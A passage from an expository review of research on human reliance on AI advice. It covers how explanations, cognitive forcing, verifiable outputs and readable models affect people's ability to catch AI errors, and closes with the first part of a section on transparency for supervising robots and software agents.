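The persuasive explanation makes her follow the advice more often but does not help her tell right advice from wrong. She rejects 10 per cent of the right advice instead of 30 per cent (less under-reliance), but she follows 90 per cent of the wrong advice instead of 70 per cent (more over-reliance).

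Her final answers still improve, from 62 correct to 74, because the adviser is usually right and she now agrees with it more. She could have got 80 by accepting all its advice without reading anything. An experimenter who reported only her accuracy would count the persuasive explanation as a success.

### Advice from an AI that is no better than you

Much of the early research had this problem. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reviewed earlier experiments in which explanations had improved people's decisions, and found that the AI alone would have done better. In one experiment, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51 per cent of the time alone and 75 per cent with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87 per cent of the time.

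Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations could help a person and an AI together do better than either would alone, which is called complementary performance. They chose tasks on which the two were about equally accurate, so that copying the AI would not be the best strategy. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. About 100 people completed each version of each task.

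Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and how confident it was, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI, and for the logic questions it was a short argument written by a person. Participants learned after each answer whether they were right. They earned a bonus for judging more than 90 per cent of the reviews correctly, which they couldn't do just by copying the AI, because it judged 84 per cent correctly.

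On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89 per cent of the time, and those who also saw highlighted words were right 88 per cent of the time, which was not a significant difference. On all three tasks, every group with AI help did better than both the AI alone and people alone, but none of the explanations significantly improved on showing the AI's confidence.

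For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But when the AI misjudged a book review, people who saw an explanation did about 5 per cent better than those who saw only the AI's confidence. Most people could recognise the AI's mistakes on those reviews without help, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that seeing such obvious errors taught them to rely on the AI less.

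The confidence scores may have left the explanations little to add. The AI misjudged eight of the 50 reviews in each set, and seven of those were among the 25 it was least confident about, so the scores already showed where most of the mistakes were likely to be. But everyone who saw the advice also saw the confidence score, so we can't tell how much the score itself helped.

Bansal and colleagues also tried adapting the explanation to the AI's confidence. When confidence was high, people saw only the evidence for the AI's answer, and when it was low, they saw evidence for both answers. People agreed less often with the uncertain advice, but they were no more accurate overall. The AI was still right in 18 of its 25 least confident judgements, so being more suspicious of all of them didn't help people identify the seven that were wrong.

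Explanations written by a person did not improve accuracy either, though people liked them. For beer reviews, 70 per cent of those who saw the human-written adaptive explanations called the AI's help useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only its confidence. The researchers analysed a sample of participants' comments about how they had used the AI. In that sample, 138 people said they had used the explanations, 29 had used them to read faster, and only 17 had used them to check the AI's reasoning.

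### Why ratings and prediction tests mislead

Researchers often test explanations with a proxy task, which is easier to run than the real one. Usually participants predict what the AI will decide instead of making a decision with its help, as when Bell and colleagues asked people to guess a model's output. Predicting the AI's decision requires participants to pay attention to the explanation, which they could ignore if they were making their own decision.

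In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020), Buçinca, Lin and colleagues compared a proxy task with a real one, using photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on each plate, and was right 75 per cent of the time. Its explanations either showed four similar plates or listed the ingredients it had recognised. In the proxy task, 183 people predicted the AI's decision. In the real task, 102 others judged the fat content themselves, most of them with the AI's advice and explanations.

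| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the proxy task (out of 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Trust in the real task (out of 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Accuracy in the real task when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Accuracy in the real task when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

In the real task, people did much better with similar plates than with lists when the AI was wrong, but they trusted the lists more, and 63 per cent preferred the AI that gave lists. A designer who went by these ratings would have chosen the explanation that left people more likely to follow bad advice. In the proxy task, people trusted the similar plates more, and the two explanations helped them predict the AI equally well, even when the explanations contained mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

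They suspect that people found the lists demanding and accepted the advice rather than work through them. They also watched 11 people do the real task while thinking aloud, a standard way to test software. Eight of the 11 preferred the similar plates, as people had in the proxy task. Talking about the explanations probably made them pay more attention, so a study can change how people do a task even when the task is realistic.

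Explanations raised overall accuracy in the real task from 68 per cent with advice alone to 74 per cent. But people without AI help were right only 46 per cent of the time on a question with two possible answers, so they could hardly judge fat content. The AI was right 75 per cent of the time, so agreeing with it more often would have improved people's accuracy whatever the explanations contained.

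### Trust without a reason

Seeing either kind of explanation raised people's trust in the food AI from 3.17 to 3.56 out of 5. Some of that increase may have nothing to do with the explanations' content. If people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, even an empty one could raise their trust. For example, "The AI chose this answer because it best fitted the data" sounds like a reason but would apply equally well to a wrong answer.

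The risk is clearest when the explanation is misleading. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which everyone judged the same biased model, so differences in trust could not have come from better advice. People trusted the model almost ten times more when they saw misleading explanations than when they saw truthful ones that revealed the bias.

The content of an explanation sometimes affects how much people rely on AI. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to change for the AI to give a different answer. For a refused loan, a single-value explanation might say that the bank would have approved it if the applicant had earned £32,000. An interval explanation would give a range, such as £30,000 to £35,000. Interval explanations made people rely on the AI more than no explanation did,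 but single-value explanations had no significant effect.

The effect of the intervals disappeared when the experimenters hid important facts about the case, which suggests that people had been using the explanations together with those facts. But the increase in reliance, like the rise from 70 to 90 per cent in the invented example, doesn't show that people became better at choosing which advice to accept.

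### Making people think first

If people accept advice because it saves effort, designers can make it harder to accept without thinking. Cognitive forcing means interrupting a decision so that the person has to think about it, as a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" does for doctors. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried three ways of doing this with AI advice:

- People made their own choice first, then saw the advice and could change their mind.
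- People waited 30 seconds before the advice appeared.
- People saw the advice only if they clicked a button to ask for it.

In this experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals. They had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a similar-tasting substitute with less, choosing each from a list of about ten. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient to replace 75 per cent of the time. Otherwise, it failed to recognise that ingredient and suggested replacing another one.

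| Choice of ingredient to remove when the AI was wrong | Advice and explanation shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient | 8% | 27% |
| The AI's wrong ingredient | 64% | 48% |
| Another wrong ingredient | 27% | 26% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance by a quarter and more than tripled the share of right choices. The three methods did not differ significantly. However, people without AI chose the right ingredient 49 per cent of the time on the same questions. Even with cognitive forcing, wrong advice led many people to miss an ingredient they would have spotted alone.

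Forcing also did not make people significantly more accurate overall. They chose the right ingredient 57 per cent of the time with forcing and 56 per cent without. Since the AI was wrong in a quarter of cases, these averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72 to 67 per cent when the AI was right. People rejected more bad advice but also made less use of good advice, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Forcing would still be worthwhile where following wrong advice does much more harm than ignoring right advice.

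The forcing designs hurt ratings less than the paper's summary suggests. People rated them significantly more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 against 2.64. Trust fell from 3.91 to 3.72 and willingness to use the system from 3.78 to 3.62, but neither fall was significant. More broadly, higher trust went with worse performance when the AI was wrong.

Buçinca and colleagues also divided people by their need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys demanding thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing helped both groups identify the ingredient to remove, with correct answers rising from 8 to 29 per cent among those who enjoyed thinking and from 9 to 26 per cent among the others. The full decision also required choosing the best replacement. The first group improved from 2 to 11 per cent on it, while the second group's rise from 3 to 6 per cent was not significant. So the evidence that forcing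 helps people who enjoy thinking more than it helps others comes mostly from a decision that few people in either group got right.

The people who enjoyed thinking were the ones who disliked the forcing. Their trust in the system and willingness to use it fell significantly, while the other group's did not. A company that surveyed these users might remove a feature that was helping them.

One way to reduce the annoyance is to use forcing only where it is likely to matter. In the beer and book experiments, slowing people down on the half of the reviews where the AI was least confident would have covered seven of its eight mistakes, but missed the eighth, which the AI made with high confidence. Researchers have since tried forcing in AI-assisted writing. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much interruption can increase mental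 effort and make people do worse.

### Making advice cheaper to check

Cognitive forcing adds effort, but an explanation could instead reduce the effort of checking. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people decide whether to check advice by weighing the effort against the benefit. In a simple version, where checking always reveals the right answer, a person should check when:

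chance that the advice is wrong × value of a right answer > effort of checking

If an adviser is wrong one time in five and a right answer earns 50 cents, checking the advice is worth 10 cents on average. Someone who would need to be paid 15 cents to solve the problem herself will accept the advice unchecked. If an explanation makes checking easy enough that she would do it for 5 cents, she will check. If a right answer earns only 1 cent, checking is worth a fifth of a cent, and hardly any explanation will make it worth her effort.

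This could explain why many explanations make no difference. A person checking highlighted words in a beer review has to read much of the review, and by then she has almost done the task herself. Vasconcelos and colleagues wanted a task in which an explanation could save a lot of work, so they used mazes.

Each maze had a starting point and four possible exits. An AI suggested an exit and was correct 80 per cent of the time. In some versions it also highlighted its path through the maze. When it was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed the line could see the mistake.

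The highlighted path reduced over-reliance only in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), where it also made people more accurate. In the smallest mazes, people could easily find the exit themselves, so the path saved them little effort. The path had no clear effect in medium mazes either.

The form of the explanation also mattered. When the AI described its path in words ("left, up, right, up" and so on), people relied on wrong advice about as much as they did with no explanation. The directions contained the same information as the highlighted line, but people had to trace them through the maze one step at a time. If people trusted any explanation simply because it was there, the directions might have increased over-reliance.

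Vasconcelos and colleagues then made errors even more obvious by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall. Nobody who saw this version accepted a wrong answer, but only 15 people saw it. The colour change also effectively told them that the AI had made a mistake, and a real AI that could mark its own errors so reliably could correct them instead.

The researchers also tested the effect of rewards by paying 114 people either 1 cent or 50 cents for each maze they solved. Over-reliance was lower when the payment was higher. Experiments that pay people the same whether or not they are right may therefore exaggerate how much people would over-rely on AI when the outcome matters to them. In a last experiment, people valued explanations more when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to follow.

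The maze experiments are good evidence that over-reliance isn't inevitable, but their explanations, unlike those for most AI advice, could prove an answer right. A path from start to exit that crosses no walls proves that the exit is right, just as valid steps prove a maths answer. A list of the symptoms that influenced a diagnosis can be accurate even when the diagnosis is wrong. The experimenters also designed the maze explanations so that they exposed every error the AI made.

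The list of ingredients in the fat-content experiment lets people check only part of the AI's advice. They can see from the photograph that the AI has mistaken apples for avocados, but they then have to work out whether the mistake changes the answer. Designers choosing an explanation should ask how much of the advice a person could confirm from it and how long that would take.

### What do the combined results show?

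Results from single experiments depend heavily on the task, so researchers have also combined them in meta-analyses. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025), a meta-analysis of 90 studies, found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable an AI system was and how much people trusted it. But the correlation can't show whether that trust was deserved, since a persuasive explanation of bad advice would strengthen the correlation as much as a useful explanation of good advice.

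*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) found that, on average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. This is a demanding standard. The AI's help raised people's accuracy at spotting fake hotel reviews from 51 to 75 per cent, but they still fell short of the standard because the AI alone was more accurate. The people who judged beer reviews did better with the AI than either did alone, but Bansal and colleagues had chosen reviews on which people and the AI were about equally accurate.

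The two meta-analyses measure different things, so their findings are compatible. A company could add explanations that increase users' trust and still get worse decisions than the AI would make alone. A designer can't use either average to determine which explanation would help with a particular task.

Combining studies of appropriate reliance is even harder because researchers disagree about what to count. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten counted every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance. Another ten measured what people did when either their first answer or the advice was right, but not both. The remaining two measured whether the advice improved or worsened the final result.

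These choices can give quite different figures for the same behaviour. Suppose a person answers 20 yes-or-no questions and then sees advice that is wrong every time. Ten of her first answers are right, and she changes six of them to match the advice. The other ten are wrong, so they already match the advice and she keeps them. She has accepted wrong advice 16 times in 20, which the first method reports as an over-reliance rate of 80 per cent. The second method considers only the ten answers that were right at first. She kept four of them, so her "relative self-reliance" is 40 per cent, and the advice misled her in the other 60 per cent of those cases.

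The second method better isolates the influence of the advice, but it requires people to answer first, and 20 of the 22 experiments included a step like this. Answering first is also one of Buçinca and colleagues' three forms of cognitive forcing, so many researchers are measuring reliance with a procedure that probably reduces over-reliance. Most everyday AI tools show their answer straight away, so people may be more careful in these experiments than outside them.

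The participants and AI systems in the experiments also differed from those in real use. Participants were novices in 20 of the 22 experiments, and seven experiments used a simulated AI. Simulating the AI lets researchers control exactly when its advice is wrong, but its errors may be unlike those of a real system. The effort needed to check the same explanation may also differ greatly between a novice and a doctor.

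The kinds of explanation that seem to help vary from study to study. Raees and Papangelis list deductive explanations, which apply general rules to a case, among the methods that improved reliance, and say that explanations based on examples had no effect. But in the fat-content experiment, examples (similar plates) helped people more than deductive explanations (ingredient lists) when the AI was wrong.

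All these measures suit advice that a person can accept or reject, but people who use language models often copy some of the text, change some of it and ignore the rest. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) therefore measured how closely people's own writing resembled the AI's. They asked people to plan events such as a camping trip or a staff retreat, and offered them plans that GPT-4 had written in early 2024. They had secretly removed an important step from each plan.

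People who used the AI's text wrote more detailed plans but tended to miss the step that the researchers had removed. In a second experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 300 people to receive the advice or not. Seeing it made people more confident in both the AI and themselves. The experiment didn't test explanations, but an explanation of the text might not reveal a missing step. Every step in the AI's plan could be sensible and clearly justified, and a reader would still have to think of the missing one herself.

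## Do people catch more errors when a system is easier to understand?

Someone who rejects every plan an AI gives her will never accept one with a missing step, but she will also throw away all the good plans. Measuring error detection therefore takes two rates:

share of errors caught = wrong outputs she rejects / all wrong outputs

share of correct outputs wrongly rejected = correct outputs she rejects / all correct outputs

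Suppose 20 of 100 answers are wrong. Without an explanation, a person rejects 10 of the wrong answers (50 per cent) and 8 of the 80 correct ones (10 per cent). If an explanation raises those rates to 70 and 30 per cent, she catches four more errors but rejects 16 more correct answers. She has become more suspicious without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the explanation raised the first rate to 70 per cent and left the second at 10, her judgement would have improved. These two cases look the same in an experiment that reports only the errors people catch.

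People may wrongly reject a correct answer because the reasoning beside it contains a mistake. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) tested language models on grade-school maths. On the hardest problems, 31.6 per cent of one model's correct answers came with invalid reasoning, so a reader who rejected every answer with invalid reasoning would reject those correct answers too.

To count the errors people catch, researchers need to know where the errors are, so they often plant them. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) planted one error in each of 42 pieces of reasoning, written in six formats. Participants had to point to the error and then choose what kind it was, which made it harder to get credit for a vague suspicion.

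### Pricing apartments with a readable model

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people to test whether a readable model helps its users. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. They all saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its number of bedrooms and its distance from the subway. Those who had a model's help also saw almost the same predictions as each other.

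Only the presentation of the model differed. The model used either two of the facts (bathrooms and floor area) or all eight, and its workings were either visible or hidden. The visible two-input model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then adjusted the total by a fixed amount.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then priced 12 more. Before seeing the model's prediction for each one, they guessed what it would be. People who could see how the two-input model worked guessed most accurately, as the researchers had expected.

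Being able to anticipate the model's predictions did not help people use them. People with the visible two-input model reported slightly more confidence in it than people with the hidden eight-input model did in theirs, but on ten ordinary apartments the two groups departed from the predictions about equally (p = .5). Both groups would have done better on average by copying the predictions.

The researchers used the last two apartments to test whether people would notice a large mistake. They invented one of these, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model didn't adjust for the mismatch, so the two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to its prediction. People who could see the model's workings stayed closer to this inflated price than people who couldn't.

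The other was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. Seeing the model's workings made no significant difference to how far people's estimates were from its prediction, but the estimates of people who could see them were further from the actual price. People who had no model gave the closest estimates to that price.

Participants gave prices instead of accepting or rejecting predictions, so the study measured how far their prices were from the predictions. A good design would move people's prices further from bad predictions and closer to good ones. When people could see the system's workings, their prices stayed closer to the worst prediction but were no closer to the good ones. When all eight inputs were visible, people's prices were further from the good predictions than the other groups' prices were. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned that last comparison, but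 they found the same pattern in a second experiment, in which 750 people saw prices a tenth as high.

### Why did seeing the workings make people worse?

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all 12 prices before they knew they would get any help. They then saw the predictions and could revise their estimates. The researchers measured how much people moved towards the prediction:

weight of advice = change in the person's estimate / distance from her first estimate to the prediction

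Someone who first estimates $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.6 million and changes her answer to $1.3 million gives the advice a weight of 0.5. People gave about the same weight to the visible two-input model and the hidden eight-input model. This time, those who could see the model's workings were also no worse at correcting its large mistakes.

The researchers considered two possible explanations for the earlier results. The numbers on the screen might have distracted people from the odd number of bathrooms, or asking people to guess the model's prediction might have affected their own estimates. People who could see the model's workings guessed its inflated price quite accurately, then had that high number in front of them when they gave their own estimate. People who couldn't see the workings guessed lower, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the odd layout.

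The fourth experiment, with 800 people, left out the guessing step. Visible workings still made people worse at correcting the mistakes, so guessing can't be the whole cause. Half the participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning helped people correct the model, and visible workings no longer made a significant difference among those who saw it. This fits the idea that the workings had distracted people, but the experiment did not track what they looked at.

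Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding a model's workings until the user asks for them, and training a second model to flag unusual cases. Every warning in their experiment appeared beside a prediction that was too high, but a real warning system would sometimes flag good predictions, and people might then reject them.

The participants were not property experts, and the model overpriced all the unusual apartments for the same reason. Readable workings can still help someone find faults. The researchers designed the unusual apartments by looking at how much the model added for a bathroom. But they were examining the model as a whole, while the participants were pricing one apartment after another.

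### Can specialists find the flaws in a model?

Data scientists examine whole models as part of their job. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 of them a model that predicted people's incomes from 1994 census data, with charts showing how each input affected the predictions. Some had an additive model, which is interpretable, and others had a black box with SHAP diagrams.

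The researchers had planted problems in the data. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, as if someone had filled in missing ages with the average. The charts then showed a sudden jump in predicted income at 38. Only four of the 11 questioned the jump. One who saw it said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

On average, the 11 participants found 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Ten realised that data from 1994 might not suit current predictions, and eight realised that 20 wrong predictions were too few to show how to improve the model. They could have worked out both without studying the charts closely. They found the other four problems only 11 times out of a possible 44. Yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

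Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. Some saw the normal charts, and others saw charts with the labels rearranged so the least important inputs appeared to matter most. People with the rearranged charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were not significantly less willing to deploy it. Across both groups, about two-thirds rated it ready to deploy. People read the interpretable model's charts more accurately than the SHAP charts, but they were not significantly more likely to voice suspicions about the model.

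Everyone in both studies worked with charts, so we can't tell whether the charts helped or hindered. The models also all came from the same flawed data, so neither study measured how often people would reject a sound model.

### Looking for a cue nobody has mentioned

A model can predict accurately by relying on irrelevant cues. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, cite a system that was meant to detect hip fractures but relied on the type of scanner used. To test whether explanations reveal such problems, they planted irrelevant cues in training images. For example, they added a hospital tag to x-rays of young children's hands, and the model learned to associate the tag with young age.

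They called a model defective if adding the cue to an image changed the model's answer to the matching category more than 85 per cent of the time, and sound if it did so less than 10 per cent of the time. They then tested three kinds of explanation: saliency maps, a ranking of the training images that most influenced a prediction, and TCAV, which measures how much a concept chosen by the user affects the output.

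Saliency maps and TCAV could reveal a visible cue, such as the tag, to someone who already knew to look for it. They were much less reliable when the cue was a blurred background. The saliency maps also tended to highlight the tag when the model did not use it, so they could lead an engineer to reject a sound model.

The researchers then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a model that identified dog breeds. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Only some knew which irrelevant cues the model might be using. The table gives the median ratings, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

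| Explanation | Sound model, cues not mentioned | Sound model, cues mentioned | Defective model, cues not mentioned | Defective model, cues mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

When people hadn't been told about the possible cues, explanations lowered the defective model's rating from 4 to 3, which suggests doubt but not rejection. Only people who knew about the cues and had TCAV tended to reject it. TCAV users have to name a concept, so the method suits someone who already has a suspicion. But telling TCAV users about the cues also lowered the sound model's rating from 4 to 3.

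*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed a different way to compare explanations of sound and defective models, and argued that some explanations may reveal unknown cues after all. But a person still has to notice the difference, usually without a sound model for comparison. People can also examine the model's internal computation directly, which let specialists predict the bracket error in Gao and colleagues' small weight-sparse transformer.

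### Checking claims with an explanation or with sources

Most people who use a language model want to know whether a particular answer is true. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) asked 80 people to judge whether each of 20 claims was true. Half the claims were false, and all came from a dataset whose writers had tried to fool readers. One group saw only the claims. The other groups also saw either ten Wikipedia passages, an explanation written by GPT-3.5, both of these, or GPT-3.5's arguments for and against the claim.

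GPT-3.5 had read the same passages and judged 78 per cent of the claims correctly. People were right about 74 per cent of the time with its explanations, 73 per cent with the passages and 59 per cent without help. They needed one minute per claim with the explanations and two and a half with the passages. The explanations therefore look like the better choice overall, but their advantage depends on whether GPT-3.5 was right.

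| What people saw | People's accuracy when GPT-3.5's explanation was right | People's accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

People who saw only the explanation caught 35 per cent of GPT-3.5's errors and wrongly rejected 13 per cent of its correct answers. When the explanation was wrong, they would have done better without it. Many said that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they knew nothing about the topic and trusted it.

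When people did catch an error from the explanation alone, they most often noticed that the explanation contradicted itself. For example, one explanation called a claim false, then gave facts that supported it. If the explanation had been wrong but consistent, people would have had little evidence of the error.

Seeing arguments both for and against a claim made people more accurate when the ordinary explanation was wrong. It made them less accurate when that explanation was right, because GPT-3.5 could write a good argument for a false claim. For example, one false claim ranked the baseball manager Joe Torre third for career wins. GPT-3.5 repeated that rank in its argument for the claim, but correctly ranked him fifth in its argument against it. Readers had to decide which to believe without seeing the sources.

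Whether people judge more accurately with explanations or passages depends on how often the AI is right. If people's accuracy in each case stayed as in the table, explanations would lead to more correct judgements than passages when the AI was right more than about 70 per cent of the time. Newer models are more accurate than GPT-3.5, so by this calculation their explanations would have a larger advantage, but people could still miss most of the remaining errors. The figures are rough because each group had only 16 people and each person saw only four or five wrong explanations on average.

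The passages contained all the necessary evidence for only 81.5 per cent of the claims. When GPT-3.5 was wrong, people with the passages were right only slightly more than half the time. Si and colleagues suggest that the claims GPT-3.5 got wrong may have been harder to verify.

### Marked doubts and written reasoning

A system can also show people where it is uncertain. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared uncertainty marks on individual tokens (words or parts of words), on the relations within an answer, and on the answer as a whole. Marking tokens made people more likely to agree with the AI but no better at detecting errors. Marking relations or the whole answer made people less confident in their own final answers.

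Marking relations also led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches. They reported relying more on the AI and its uncertainty marks, although they did not agree with the AI more often. They may have treated the marks as a substitute for checking, which is risky because a language model can make mistakes in text that isn't marked as uncertain.

Some people look for errors in a model's reasoning. Eight of the nine experienced users surveyed in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), which designed a tool for this purpose, said they reviewed such reasoning sometimes or often. Whether people find the errors depends partly on the kind of error. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted flaws in the reasoning it showed people and found that omitted steps were the hardest to detect. People seemed to assume that the missing step was too obvious to mention. Those who missed a flaw often still reported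 high trust in the model.

Shorter reasoning can therefore be easier to understand but harder to check. Bhambri and colleagues also had people rate how well they understood summaries of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The summaries scored 4.55 out of 5, about a point more than the full text. But a summary leaves out steps on purpose, so when a step is missing, a reader may be unable to tell whether the original reasoning included it.

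### A robot that shows it is stuck

People who see that a robot has failed may not know what it was trying to do or why it failed. If a robot grips a cup and stops, it could have run out of power or crashed, or the cup could be too heavy for it to lift. In *Expressing Robot Incapability*, Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018) designed motion that shows both what the robot is trying to do and why it can't.

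Their robot keeps its hand where it got stuck and uses the rest of its body to imitate the movement the hand would have made. If the cup is too heavy, the robot holds on to it and lifts its elbow. If a shelf won't move, the robot leans towards it. The planner looks for a smooth movement that avoids collisions and gives each body part a high score for:

distance moved × (cosine of the angle from the intended direction)^k

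A large movement is easier to see, but it shows the robot's goal only if it goes in the right direction. Suppose the goal is to lift a cup, and the robot's elbow could move either 30 centimetres straight up or 50 centimetres up at 45 degrees. With k = 1, the scores are 30 and about 35, so the planner chooses the slanted movement. With k = 3, which penalises the slant more heavily, the scores are 30 and about 18, so it chooses the vertical one. The researchers used k = 3 in their final tests.

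They also tried having each body part move as it would in a successful attempt, but the result could be misleading. For example, when the robot tried to push the shelf, its arm swung to the left. In early tests, people preferred a fast attempt followed by a slower return, repeated three times.

In the main experiment, 120 people watched videos of a robot failing at one of five tasks. Some saw the new motion, and others saw the robot repeatedly move back and return to the point where it had failed. When asked to rank four possible goals, 95 per cent of those who saw the new motion put the right one first, compared with 60 per cent of those who saw the repeated failure. The people who saw the new motion also ranked the true cause higher among five possibilities, with an average rank of 1.98 compared with 3.02. They trusted the robot more and were more willing to help it.

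The new motion therefore helped people diagnose a failure. The experiment didn't test whether it helped them notice one, because every video showed a failure. The robot also has to detect a problem before it can act it out, so it wouldn't make this movement if it delivered the wrong cup without detecting the mistake. Because the method works only when the hand can't move any further, it couldn't show that the robot had failed to see the cup.

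### What does a person need to be able to check?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only when they help people verify the answer. Fok and Weld compare a useful explanation to the solution of a puzzle that is hard to solve but easy to check. For example, colouring a map with three colours so that no neighbouring countries match may take a long time, but anyone can quickly check the finished map.

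Fok and Weld compared 29 results from earlier experiments. In the five where they judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, people and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but they also did when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence, without an explanation. Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, so their count is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

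An explanation can support one conclusion but not another. For example, a path through a maze can show that it leads to an exit, but not that the exit is the nearest one. Fok and Weld therefore predict that showing a path would not help people choose the nearest of three exits unless they could see the shortest path to each. An answer can also be right even if its explanation is faulty, so a person who finds a fault still has to solve the problem herself.

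The table compares this idea with designs from several of the experiments.

| Design | Effect on catching errors | What people could check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Visible workings of a price model | Worse, unless people estimated first or saw a warning | The sum, but not whether the price was right |
| Warning about an unusual apartment | Better | The unusual fact |
| AI explanation of a claim | Worse than no help | Mainly whether the text contradicted itself |
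| Wikipedia passages | Better than an AI explanation | The claim, if the evidence was there |
| Uncertainty marks on tokens | No improvement | Nothing new about the facts |
| Highlighted path in a large maze | Better | The whole answer |

Designs that helped people compare an answer with the facts or the rules of the task usually did better than designs that only described or defended the answer. The human test of prover-verifier games fits this pattern, because people could work through the clearer maths solutions themselves. But verification doesn't explain why people did worse when they saw workings that couldn't help them check a price, so Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' point about distraction matters too.

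People can also miss errors when they have the means to check. Those who had both the passages and GPT-3.5's explanation could compare the two, and took 2.7 minutes per claim. But when the explanation was wrong, they judged the claim correctly 43 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for people who had only the passages. The groups were small, but the gap suggests that a wrong verdict can mislead people even when the evidence is in front of them. Asking people to read the sources and decide before they see the AI's answer might help, as estimating first did with the apartments.

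Fok and Weld limit their argument to single decisions and accept that explanations may be more useful for debugging. Someone looking for an unknown flaw in a model has no proposed answer to check, so she must first suspect that something is wrong. The data scientists who saw a jump at age 38 had good reason to be suspicious but mostly did not investigate it.

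## Does transparency help people supervise robots and software agents?

Someone directing a group of drones has to understand what they are doing, and what will probably happen next, in time to change it. The drones keep moving while she reads, whereas the data scientists who saw predicted income jump at age 38 could study the chart for as long as they liked.

Psychologists call this knowledge situation awareness. Mica Endsley's 1995 theory divides it into three levels: perceiving the important things in a changing environment, understanding what they mean together, and predicting what will happen next. The third level depends on the first two. For example, a ship's navigator might notice another vessel, realise that it is on a crossing course, and expect the two ships to meet in ten minutes.

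### What the agent is doing, why, and what it expects

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, used Endsley's levels to sort the information a machine could show its supervisor:

- Level 1 covers what the agent is doing, including its current state, its goal and the action it proposes.
- Level 2 covers why, including its reasoning and the constraints it took into account.
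- Level 3 covers what it expects to happen, how likely its plan is to succeed and how uncertain these predictions are.

A robot carrying supplies might display "turning left at the bridge" at level 1, "the direct road would use too much fuel" at level 2, and "arriving in 12 minutes unless the road is flooded" at level 3.

A designer can leave out a level of information. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its expected result. They also expected that more information would take more effort to read. A machine can save some of that effort by making predictions for the operator, or by using an icon's size or colour instead of text.

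Chen and colleagues aimed for appropriate reliance. They did not expect trust to rise with transparency, because an operator should trust an agent less if a display reveals that it is unreliable.

### Choosing between an agent's plans

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) tested the three levels on college students who played the operator of a group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended one plan and offered an alternative. Every student completed eight missions with each of three displays, and the recommended plan was wrong in three of every eight.

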